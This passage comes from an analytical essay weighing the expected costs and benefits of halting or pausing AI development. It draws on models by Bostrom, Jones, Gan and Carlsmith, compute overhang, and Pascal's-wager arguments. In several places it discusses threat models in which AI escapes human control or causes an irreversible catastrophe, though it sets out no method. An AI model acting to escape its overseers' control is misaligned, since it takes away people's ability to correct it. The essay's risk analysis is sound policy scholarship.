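A halt would also hit an investment boom. UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimates that companies' AI-related capital spending exceeds $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, and that US investment in AI equipment is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend. Suddenly stopping investment on that scale could cause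 a recession.

Much of this money is a bet on continued growth. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reports that big technology companies plan to spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, and that they need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify it, up from about $50 billion when the article was published.

However, if AI is going to stall, investors who are counting on much better models will be disappointed with or without a halt. A halt would make investment fall sooner. It would also save the money companies would have spent pursuing improvements that never came, a saving that the formula for C leaves out. The crash might even be milder if it came sooner, because companies would have borrowed less. A halt adds to the damage mainly if it comes as a surprise, or if it also stops investment in data centres that would have run existing models profitably.

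### Nuclear power as a precedent

Nuclear power, like an AI that stalls below AGI, was valuable without transforming the whole economy. From the late 1970s, American utilities started almost no new reactors for more than three decades. Regulation was one reason, though people still dispute how much of the rise in building costs it caused. In the comments on economist Robin Hanson's post about pausing AI, one participant called nuclear energy "the classic example" of a change that opponents have blocked indefinitely. Another objected that the United States still has 94 working reactors and China 63, and was told that the potential was vastly larger. The American reactors that kept running are like the existing AI models people would keep using during a halt.

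The American economy continued to grow, so a lasting restriction on one important technology needn't impoverish a country. But we can't tell from that growth how much cheaper or cleaner electricity could have been. For decades, coal and gas plants polluted the air while generating much of the power that reactors might have supplied. One commenter argued that wind and solar power have since made nuclear energy an intermediate step at best. If so, the yearly loss shrank as substitutes improved, whereas the formula for C keeps it constant for ever. The main substitute for missing AI would be human labour, which is expensive and doesn't get cheaper as a country grows richer, so the loss from halting AI might shrink more slowly.

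Americans could also see what they were missing by looking at France, which kept building reactors. Another commenter pointed out that a global pause on AI would leave no outside adopter to show what people were missing. A mistaken halt could therefore last longer.

### Benefits of a halt without AGI

AI can do harm without being AGI, so a halt may avert some harm even if AGI is impossible. Let H be the extra harm that AI would do each year at its stalling point. If harm grows in step with capability, the earlier formula applies to it too, and the net cost of a permanent halt is

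(G − H)k/(r(r + k)) + M/r.

A permanent halt could therefore be worthwhile even without any risk from AGI, but only if the extra harm from better models exceeded their extra benefits by more than the cost of enforcement. Someone who expects future models to do more good than harm should reject a permanent halt in this case.

A pause can do better because people can use the time to prepare. Suppose H is a tenth of G. With the usual values of k and r, a one-year pause forgoes benefits worth 0.86G and saves about 0.09G by delaying the harm. Ignoring enforcement, the pause breaks even if a year of preparation permanently reduces the harm by about 27%.

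Extra time might help software security. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents make attacks tailored to individual victims cheap enough to attempt on a large scale. As an invented example, suppose existing models can find 10,000 flaws in a company's software, and its engineers can fix 4,000 a year. During a halt, they would finish in two and a half years. If better models exposed another 4,000 flaws every year, the backlog would never shrink. A natural stall would eventually let the engineers catch up too, so a halt would prevent only the attacks that would have happened before then.

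During a halt, attackers would keep their existing models and defenders would not get better ones. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI that can attack software in controlled settings, so that they find weaknesses before attackers do. A halt that blocked this work could leave defenders worse off. Other kinds of misuse involve the same uncertainty, because a pause helps only if precautions improve faster than criminals learn to use the models they already have.

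Workers might benefit from a slower transition. According to remarks published by the US Federal Reserve (2026), the long-run effects of AI are likely to be profoundly positive, but the effect on workers depends partly on how society handles the change. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, unemployment among people in cognitive occupations rises from 2.9% to 4.5% by 2030, partly because it takes time to move into a different kind of job. A pause would give governments more time to retrain people, but they may not use it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which summarises the survey by Karger and colleagues, reports that 72% of economists support a retraining programme, but that they see only a 10% chance of the government introducing one.

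## What does a halt cost if AGI is possible?

If AGI is possible, a halt may delay both better software and cures for most diseases, and people who might otherwise have lived much longer will die in the meantime. A halt may also prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone. Its net value depends mostly on how quickly the danger shrinks during it and on whether people not yet born count.

### What success would be worth

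In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers this to other writers' comparison with Russian roulette, since someone who declines to play roulette stays healthy.

He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could give everyone the health of a 20-year-old and keep them that way. In rich countries roughly 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds die each year, so someone who always faced that risk would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Suppose that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately with probability x. Launching it raises life expectancy if

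(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

More generally, let m₀ be the yearly risk of death today and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching at once then beats never launching if

x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The 97% figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing. Bostrom doesn't distinguish precisely between AGI and superintelligence, but an AGI that only matched human experts might bring gains closer to 20 years than to 1,360. The figure also compares launching now with a permanent halt, so it can't be used to judge whether a pause would be worthwhile.

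Economic growth alone would justify only much smaller risks. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when rapid AI progress should continue if it might cause extinction. In Bostrom's summary of the model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on curvature, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Every doubling of income is equally valuable at a curvature of 1, but at a curvature of 2 each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

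In a simplified version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption but risks 1% of all future life. The planner should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the gain then only just matches the risk. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and it reaches that threshold sooner when the curvature is higher.

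| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a curvature of 2, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of only 14%, and with a curvature of 3, only 8%.

Bostrom notes that the planner in Jones's model tolerates far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. The planner is then risking years of life to gain years of life, and extra years don't lose their value as people get richer. If AI left consumption unchanged but doubled remaining life from 40 years to 80, it would be worth a one-off risk of up to 50% at any curvature of the utility function, or 23% for someone who discounts the future at 3% a year.

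The high value of life also justifies spending a lot on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses US policymakers' valuation of a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger would arrive within two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how well the spending works. In most cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% is justified without counting future generations. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

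### How long to wait

Developers can also launch later, after safety research has made AI less dangerous. Bostrom models this by supposing that a launch today would cause a catastrophe with probability p₀, and that this risk falls at a steady rate r. If the launch happens after t years, people can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term counts life before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

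p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting loses more life than it saves. The next table applies the formula to several starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Risk if launched today | Falls 2% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
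| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when safety research is fast, because the work is soon done. Slow research often makes waiting pointless, because people die during the wait and the risk hardly changes. Delays of more than ten years are best only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens it to 11.3 years, because the distant benefits of success then count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait would be 3.6 years, because waiting would at first raise the chance of success faster than the delay reduced the value of succeeding.

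People would prefer different launch dates depending on how long they have left to live. In the same case, without discounting, someone with ten years left should want a delay of about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that policies that give priority to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

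*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to let safety improve during a pause. Houlden later found an error in the code that calculated the best pause. In the corrected version, pausing is the best option in some cases.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate that leaves people 40 years to live on average, which means 2.5% die each year, or 200 million in a population of eight billion. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites add up to only about 62 million a year. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this criticism in an essay on restraining AI development and uses an annual rate of 0.75%. That rate suits a delay of a few years but would be too low over several decades, because the people alive today would grow old.

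If a life is valued at $10 million, a 0.75% risk of death is equivalent to losing $75,000 per person. So if superintelligence would otherwise have ended nearly all deaths, delaying it by a year could cost most of a year's GDP per head, counting only the lives lost. If AI instead made ten years of slow progress and then stalled, a one-year pause would cost only about 4% of US GDP. The gross cost of a pause could therefore be many times higher if AGI is possible, although the pause could also avert more harm.

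Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In *Astronomical Waste*, published more than twenty years earlier, Bostrom (2003) considered a utilitarian view on which every possible future life counts equally. He estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Extinction would lose far more than a delay would, because galaxies last for billions of years and all of that time would be lost. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

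The two papers are consistent. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed. But the figure of ten million years depends heavily on the assumption that delay loses almost none of the future's value. If each year of delay loses a fraction d of that value, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies waiting roughly 0.01/d years. For a future lasting a billion years, d is about one in a billion, which gives ten million years. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, destroys humanity's future. If superintelligence would remove that danger, d is at least 0.1%, and the same reduction in risk justifies waiting only about ten years. With a discount rate of 3%, it justifies waiting about four months.

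Even so, counting future generations usually favours a longer wait. The table below applies Bostrom's formula to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| What counts | Yearly loss from waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 9 years | 19% |
| People alive now, Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 20 years | 6% |
| Humanity's long-term survival | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |

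Counting future generations also raises Jones's estimate of how much is worth spending on safety, to 29.5% of GDP a year, according to Klement's investment newsletter, *preventing the terminator scenario*.

Carlsmith concludes that delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. That seems easy for several years, but perhaps not for decades. Carlsmith also criticises supporters of restraint who would halt AI over a 1% risk without asking how quickly it would fall. If a 1% risk fell by a twentieth each year, waiting a year would remove 0.05 percentage points of AI risk while exposing humanity to 0.1 points of other risks.

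Carlsmith also doubts that Bostrom has captured what existing people want. If they valued centuries of extra life as much as Bostrom assumes in his model, they would be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but few are.

### When to pause

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers can build AGI but before they use it widely. Researchers could then study the real system, run it under restrictions and have it help with safety work. He expects safety to improve very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and more slowly after that. Suppose a year of research cuts a 20% risk by a tenth before AGI exists and by half afterwards. A one-year pause would lead to about the same number of deaths in either case, but the remaining risk would be 18% if the pause came before AGI and 10% if it came afterwards.

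Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause for some months or a few years. In some scenarios in his model, the best choice is to speed up development so that the most productive period for safety research begins sooner. Tests could help determine when to end the pause. The plan relies on developers being willing and able to stop when AGI is most tempting to use, and Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

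It also assumes that AI can cause the catastrophe only when someone launches it. The economist Li Gan (2026) drops this assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan's model follows a company from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering until AI beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The company divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

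At each moment the danger per month, or hazard, is

λ = (h + kv)e^(−S).

Here h is the danger from a model of current capability, k is the danger from each unit of further progress, v is the pace of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to H = 1.386.

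A pause stops the danger from further progress, but the current model remains dangerous. Gan calculates the value of a one-month pause as mA − w, where m is the safety knowledge gained that month, A is the hazard still to come if development continues, and w is the hazard from the current model during the pause. At the start, this value is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, a reduction of about 0.117 in cumulative hazard, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

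The value of a month's pause falls as development proceeds and becomes negative at month 15.9. By then the current model is very dangerous, and there is less future hazard for new knowledge to reduce. If the company moves computing power from capability research to safety research during the pause, it learns about 2.2 times as fast. A month's pause at the start is then worth 0.255, enough to lower the probability to about 68%, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If the company gives all its computing power to customers instead, pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

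Gan seems to favour an earlier pause than Bostrom, but Gan's starting point is already late in AI development. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, Gan finds that the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then reduces the probability of catastrophe by only about three percentage points more than pausing at once. Waiting until the last moment would be dangerous, because three-quarters of the hazard at full speed comes in the final three months.

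These figures follow from assumptions that nobody has been able to test. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the probability from 75% to 40%, a drop that is also the AI Futures Project's judgement. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5–10%. If the probability at full speed were 10%, and safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, a month's pause at the start would save about 0.009 of cumulative hazard, a thirteenth of what it would save at 75%.

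Customers would also lose services during a pause. In one policy from Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the company spends 7.5 months on safety research alone, then develops AI along its original path while giving safety a larger share of its computing power than before. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%. Gan also finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research could lower the probability from 75% to 51% without delaying any level of AI capability, though customers would lose 11.5% of their services during the 18 months. The benefit of a pause is therefore only the safety it adds beyond what a company could achieve without stopping.

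### The case for restraint

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think catastrophe is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current knowledge. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to Carlsmith, they don't expect today's researchers to solve the problem even with more time, and would use the ban to make humans more intelligent first. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains.

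Bostrom's formula can support a ban if the risk is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait about 16 years. If it stays at 99%, it is best never to launch. Their dispute with Bostrom is therefore largely about how dangerous superintelligence is and how quickly research can make it safer, and the formula can't settle either question.

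Carlsmith's case for restraint doesn't require near-certain doom. At each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure the next generation of AI won't escape their control. Human experts are scarce and slow, so it helps that AI can do much of this research. But the AI needs time too, and people must first make sure it is safe. If development moves faster than this work, humanity could lose control even though the problem was solvable. Carlsmith thinks that opponents of restraint who accept this scenario as realistic have, in effect, no plan for surviving it.

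Carlsmith would rather build the ability to stop than commit to one long pause. Regulators would approve each new stage when developers showed it was safe enough, and safety research would continue throughout. Carlsmith rejects the view that people worried about AI should abandon that research and work only for a ban.

A halt can make things worse if only one country stops. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Compared with racing and winning, halting together lowers the risk by 40 percentage points, but halting alone raises it by 10 if the rival then wins. Each country has good reason to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, but neither can easily check that the other is holding back.

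### Overhang

A halt may also store up danger for later. When it ends, developers could use the whole overhang in chips and algorithms at once.

Gan notes that the computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. If both trends continued through a two-year halt, developers would have 2⁴ = 16 times as much computing power and could use it 2³ = 8 times as efficiently.

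| What keeps improving during the halt | Increase available when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 128-fold |
| Chips only | 16-fold |
| Algorithms only | 8-fold |
| Neither | none |

Without a halt, developers would have made the 128-fold increase in steps over two years, and could have learned from each model before training the next. After a halt, they could make the whole increase in a single training run. Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, partly because society would have had no chance to adapt to intermediate models. Overhang therefore lowers the gross cost of a halt, but it may also undo some of the safety gained.

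Catching up quickly after a pause may reduce the danger. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power grows during the pause, so the company later spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. This result assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger per month. If the danger rises faster than that, the pause could make catastrophe more likely.

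Supporters of a halt can reply that it should cover chips and research as well as training. If a two-year halt froze the supply of chips and slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual rate, the overhang would be only about 1.7-fold. Chips are easier to control than research, because a large data centre is much easier to find than a secret research team. Carlsmith calculates that, at the usual rate of algorithmic progress, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

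Carlsmith expects that a large group of countries could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling computing power, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research. To be highly confident that no one was doing research in secret, the countries would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds much more frightening than controls on chips. Preventing overhang in a long halt could therefore require much more intrusive enforcement.

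## How do the two cases combine into an expected cost?

The more likely someone thinks AI progress is to stall on its own, the less they should expect a halt to cost. They should also expect less benefit from a halt. If a halt would be worthwhile without a stall, its expected benefit falls faster than its expected cost as a stall becomes more likely.

Let p be the probability that AI progress would stall below AGI and also below the level at which AI could cause a catastrophe. Let S be the gross cost of a halt if progress would have stalled, and A the gross cost if it wouldn't. Let B be the harm the halt averts if progress wouldn't have stalled. In the other case, assume for simplicity that it averts none. Then

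expected gross cost = pS + (1 − p)A,

expected net value = (1 − p)(B − A) − pS.

The net value is positive when

B > A + S × p/(1 − p).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of a stall, which are 9 to 1 if p is 90%.

Suppose a pause lasts one year, and let G again be the yearly value of the improvement still to come before a stall. On the earlier assumptions, the pause costs 0.86G if AI would have stalled. Suppose it costs 10G if AI would not have stalled, which would be half a year's output if G were 5% of GDP. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of enforcement.

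The last column of the table converts B into a reduction in the risk of human extinction. At $10 million a life, lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth about 20G.

| Probability of a stall (p) | Expected gross cost | B needed to justify the pause | Equivalent cut in extinction risk if AI doesn't stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10G | 10G | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 5.4G | 10.9G | 0.5 points |
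| 0.9 | 1.8G | 17.7G | 0.9 points |
| 0.99 | 0.95G | 95G | 4.8 points |

Someone who is 99% sure of a stall expects the pause to cost less than a fifth of what someone who is 50% sure expects. But to be worthwhile, the pause must avert almost nine times as much harm, because its chance of averting any is 1% rather than 50%. The reconstructed argument emphasizes the lower cost but omits the increase in the harm that the pause must avert.

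The first two rows show that a moderate chance of a stall hardly matters, since raising p from zero to 0.5 raises the B needed by less than a tenth. For people in that range, the main question is whether B exceeds A. The size of S matters only to someone who is nearly certain of a stall, and the trends of 2026 make such certainty hard to defend. The same is true of the cost of enforcement. If enforcement adds 0.5G in both cases, B must rise by 1G when p is 0.5 and by 50G when p is 0.99.

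### A ceiling above the danger level

AI could also stop short of AGI after it has become dangerous. Let q be the probability of such a ceiling, C the gross cost of a halt in that case, and D the harm averted. The expected net value becomes

(1 − p − q)(B − A) + q(D − C) − pS.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance and thinks B is only 12G. If they treat the other 90% as harmless stalls, the pause has an expected net value of −0.6G, so they should oppose it. Now suppose they accept that in 20 of those 90 percentage points, AI stalls at a level high enough to help someone cause a deadly pandemic. Let C be 2G and D be 20G, the value of removing a 10-percentage-point risk of a pandemic that kills one person in ten. The expected net value rises to +3.2G, although the probability of AGI hasn't changed.

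With the same figures, even someone certain that AGI is impossible should support the pause if q is above about 5%. But a pause averts harm worth 20G only if people use the time to prevent it, and much of the misuse that already happens does far less harm than a pandemic.

### When the wager works

Supporters of a halt can turn the two-case formula into a wager in which halting loses us little if AGI is impossible and saves us if it is possible. The table shows each result relative to carrying on.

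| | AI would stall | AI wouldn't stall |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | −S | B − A |
| Carry on | 0 | 0 |

If S were zero and B were greater than A, halting could never turn out worse than carrying on and might turn out better, so nobody would need to estimate p. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal initially argued for belief in God this way, claiming that a person who bets on God gains everything if God exists and loses nothing otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. He then imagined an opponent who objects, "I may perhaps wager too much." The same objection applies to a halt, because S isn't zero. Supporters of a halt therefore have to show that (B − A)/S is greater than the odds of a stall. At odds of nine to one, the net gain from halting if AI doesn't stall must be more than nine times the loss if it does.

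The wager works best for precautions that cost little. In the version Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite, safety research is worth trying even if AGI turns out so different that the research is useless. A halt would cost far more, so the same reasoning doesn't automatically apply to it.

The wager works better still for measures that would be worth taking even in a world without AGI. Cory Doctorow, a writer who doubts that present techniques will lead to intelligence, describes a debate with Bengio in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026). Doctorow offers a "side-bet" in which they first build open and auditable public alternatives to the big technology companies' products. Doctorow wants these anyway, and promises to help fight a dangerous AI if one still looms afterwards. If he is right about their value, S is negative and the wager works at any p. For a halt, S is negative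 only if the harm it averts exceeds its costs even when AI stalls.

The wager can fail because S is large. For a permanent halt, S was 29G under the earlier assumptions, so at odds of nine to one, the net gain in the other case must exceed 261G for the wager to succeed. A permanent halt also gives up everything a safe AGI would have provided, which makes that threshold harder to reach.

Even a ban aimed only at superintelligence would have to cover much other AI development, because nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) prohibits activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. It forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶, which is a hundred times that limit. The treaty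 also forbids further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations, which would limit how far companies could adapt them to new uses. If superintelligence is impossible, the world would lose all this ordinary progress to prevent something that could never have happened.

The wager also fails if the halt doesn't work. Rivals might evade it, or safety researchers might learn nothing useful during it. If the halt has only an even chance of averting the harm, the harm must be twice as large to justify the same cost. When p is 0.9, the harm would have to be 35G instead of 17.7G.

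The halt may also add risk. Suppose it carries a one in a thousand chance of a disaster as bad as extinction, whether or not AI would have stalled. That adds 2G to the cost of the halt in both cases, which raises the B needed from 17.7G to 37.7G at a p of 0.9, and from 95G to 295G at 0.99. Even small dangers from enforcement therefore matter a great deal if a stall is very likely.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, support a global halt and think it would make loss of control, misuse and war unlikely. But they rate the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, as medium both under a halt and in a future where governments barely regulate AI, so by their ratings a halt adds little to this risk. However, they expect AI to become extremely capable. If it stalled instead, lightly regulated AI would be less useful to dictators, and a larger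 share of the lock-in risk would come from the powers governments needed to enforce a halt.

### Objections to Pascal's wager

Pascal's best-known argument works even if the believer loses something, because it assumes that the loss is finite and that the reward is infinite if God exists. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so it makes no difference how unlikely God's existence is. Critics who compare the case for a halt to Pascal's wager usually mean that it relies on the enormity of what is at stake to outweigh a tiny probability.

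Bengio answers the charge that he is repeating Pascal's wager by arguing that the probability isn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing harm on the scale of human extinction. He adds that the losses needn't be infinite to be unacceptable. This is a good answer, but it doesn't establish that a halt is worthwhile, which depends on how much a halt would reduce that 5% chance.

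The survey figure also limits p. If a stall rules out extinction, someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can't consistently put p above 95%. If they put p at 90%, they must give extinction a 50% chance if AI doesn't stall. In the example, a one-year pause would then be worthwhile if it removed about a fiftieth of that risk.

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, the philosopher Derek Leben lists four prominent objections to Pascal's wager. Two are that people can't force themselves to believe something and that it is wrong to believe for the sake of a reward. Neither applies to a halt, which requires action, not belief. A third is that infinite value may make no sense, but every quantity in the formulas above is finite.

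The more important objection is that there are many possible gods, and one might punish people for betting on the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him. Halting AI development would be like wagering for this god if the halt made catastrophe more likely.

Leben applies the objection to AI. He accepts that AI might plausibly destroy humanity, but thinks humanity might also plausibly die out for lack of a superintelligent AI to protect it. He argues that if both losses are infinite, they cancel out, so people should build AI for its ordinary benefits.

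Infinite losses don't cancel in this way, since infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Suppose building AI carried a 10% chance of extinction and never building it carried a 1% chance. Under Leben's reasoning, these options would be equal, but almost everyone would prefer the smaller chance. A permanent halt would still risk his second catastrophe, and the right way to include that risk is to estimate its probability. For a one-year pause, the probability is probably small. If superintelligence could remove all dangers other than AI, the upper limit would be Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for those dangers combined.

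Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* discusses further difficulties that don't require infinite stakes, such as extremely low probabilities. If only people now alive count, B can't be more than about 2,000G, the value of saving everyone from certain death. Someone who is more than about 99.96% sure of a harmless stall should then reject the pause even if it worked perfectly. If trillions of future people count, B has no such limit, and a supporter could justify almost any halt by assuming a larger future. Many people distrust expected value when it leads to such conclusions.

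The other difficulty is that a probability may be imprecise. If we can say only that p lies between 0.9 and 0.99, the B needed is between 17.7G and 95G, so the formula gives no answer for a pause that averts 50G of harm.

### Betting on a stall

Sceptics can make the opposite bet and continue development, expecting a stall to make a halt unnecessary. They gain S if progress stalls and lose B − A if it doesn't. If B is 30G and the other figures stay the same, the bet is worthwhile only if p is above about 96%.

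The evidence for a stall doesn't come close to supporting that number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the OECD's stall scenario plausible, which doesn't mean highly probable, and the scenario runs only until 2030. For the sceptic's argument, p must be the probability that progress stalls permanently below the danger level, so a lull from 2027 to 2032 wouldn't count.

Zhuo and colleagues consider the same bet in computer security. They accept that if AI progress stalls, the worst attacks may never happen and existing kinds of safeguard might be enough. But they call it risky to plan on a stall, because current AI already strains defences and AI has often advanced quickly after a quiet period. Russell's bus driver makes the same bet for his passengers when he trusts that the fuel will run out before the bus reaches the cliff.

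The bet's one advantage is that sceptics can abandon it if AI keeps improving. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for the danger to arrive with buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. Whether waiting is that foolish depends on how much people would learn in the meantime and whether they could still act on it.

### What a halt does to the evidence

Doctorow objects to the AI version of Pascal's wager by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He is thinking of the money companies spend on building AI. If $1.4 trillion hasn't produced AGI, they can always say it will take a few trillion more. A halt makes the question even harder to answer, because it removes the best evidence about whether AI would have stalled.

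Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI has a ceiling at today's level. If it does, there is a 90% chance that test scores will stay flat over the next year. (It isn't 100% because the tests are imperfect and might show a rise.) If there is no such ceiling, scores will stay flat only if there is a lull, which has a 15% chance. Now suppose that development continues and the scores do stay flat. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a ceiling is now

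(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.18/0.30 = 60%.

| What happens in the year | Chance if there is a ceiling | Chance if there isn't | Probability of a ceiling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development continues, scores stay flat | 90% | 15% | 60% |
| Development continues, scores rise | 10% | 85% | 3% |
| Development halts, scores stay flat | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Under a complete halt, scores stay flat whether or not there is a ceiling, so you should still believe that there is a 20% chance of one. Three flat years wouldn't be evidence that AI had reached its limit. This would make the halt difficult to judge afterwards, because opponents couldn't show that it had cost a great deal and supporters couldn't show that progress would have stopped anyway.

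Even without a halt, further flat years may provide little evidence of a ceiling, because lulls tend to last even when there is none. If one flat year makes another 70% likely without a ceiling, a second flat year would raise the probability of a ceiling only from 60% to about 66%. A year of progress is much more informative, because it almost rules out a ceiling at the old level.

### The value of waiting to find out

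Knowing whether AI will stall is valuable only if it could change the decision about pausing. Suppose again that B is 30G and p is 0.9. Pausing now has an expected net value of 1.2G. Someone who knew whether AI would stall would pause only if it wouldn't, for an expected value of 0.1 × 20G = 2G. The knowledge is therefore worth about 0.8G, which is pS, the expected cost of pausing needlessly. If S is small, as assumed in the wager, finding out first adds little. For someone so sure of a stall that they would otherwise carry on, the knowledge is worth (1 − p)(B − A), because they would pause if they learned that AI wouldn't stall.

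The flat year in the previous example wouldn't change the decision. It raises the probability of a ceiling to 60%, but if B is 30G, the pause remains worthwhile until that probability reaches 96%. The threshold would be even higher if the ceiling were at today's level, because a pause would then give up no further progress.

People who wait for information may also reach the danger before the information arrives. Suppose that one more year of development would reveal for certain whether AI will stall. At a p of 0.9, waiting is better than pausing now only if there is at least a 61% chance that people would recognise the danger and stop in time. At a p of 0.5, that chance must be at least 96%. Both thresholds are too low, because a single year would reveal much less.

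*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that people would stop in time. Developers have a poor understanding of how their AI works, and methods for looking inside it can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Experts may therefore disagree about whether a new model is dangerous, while companies have a financial reason to play down the risk. Barnett and Scher want governments to make stopping in time more likely by building the legal and technical means to halt AI development, even before anyone agrees to use them.

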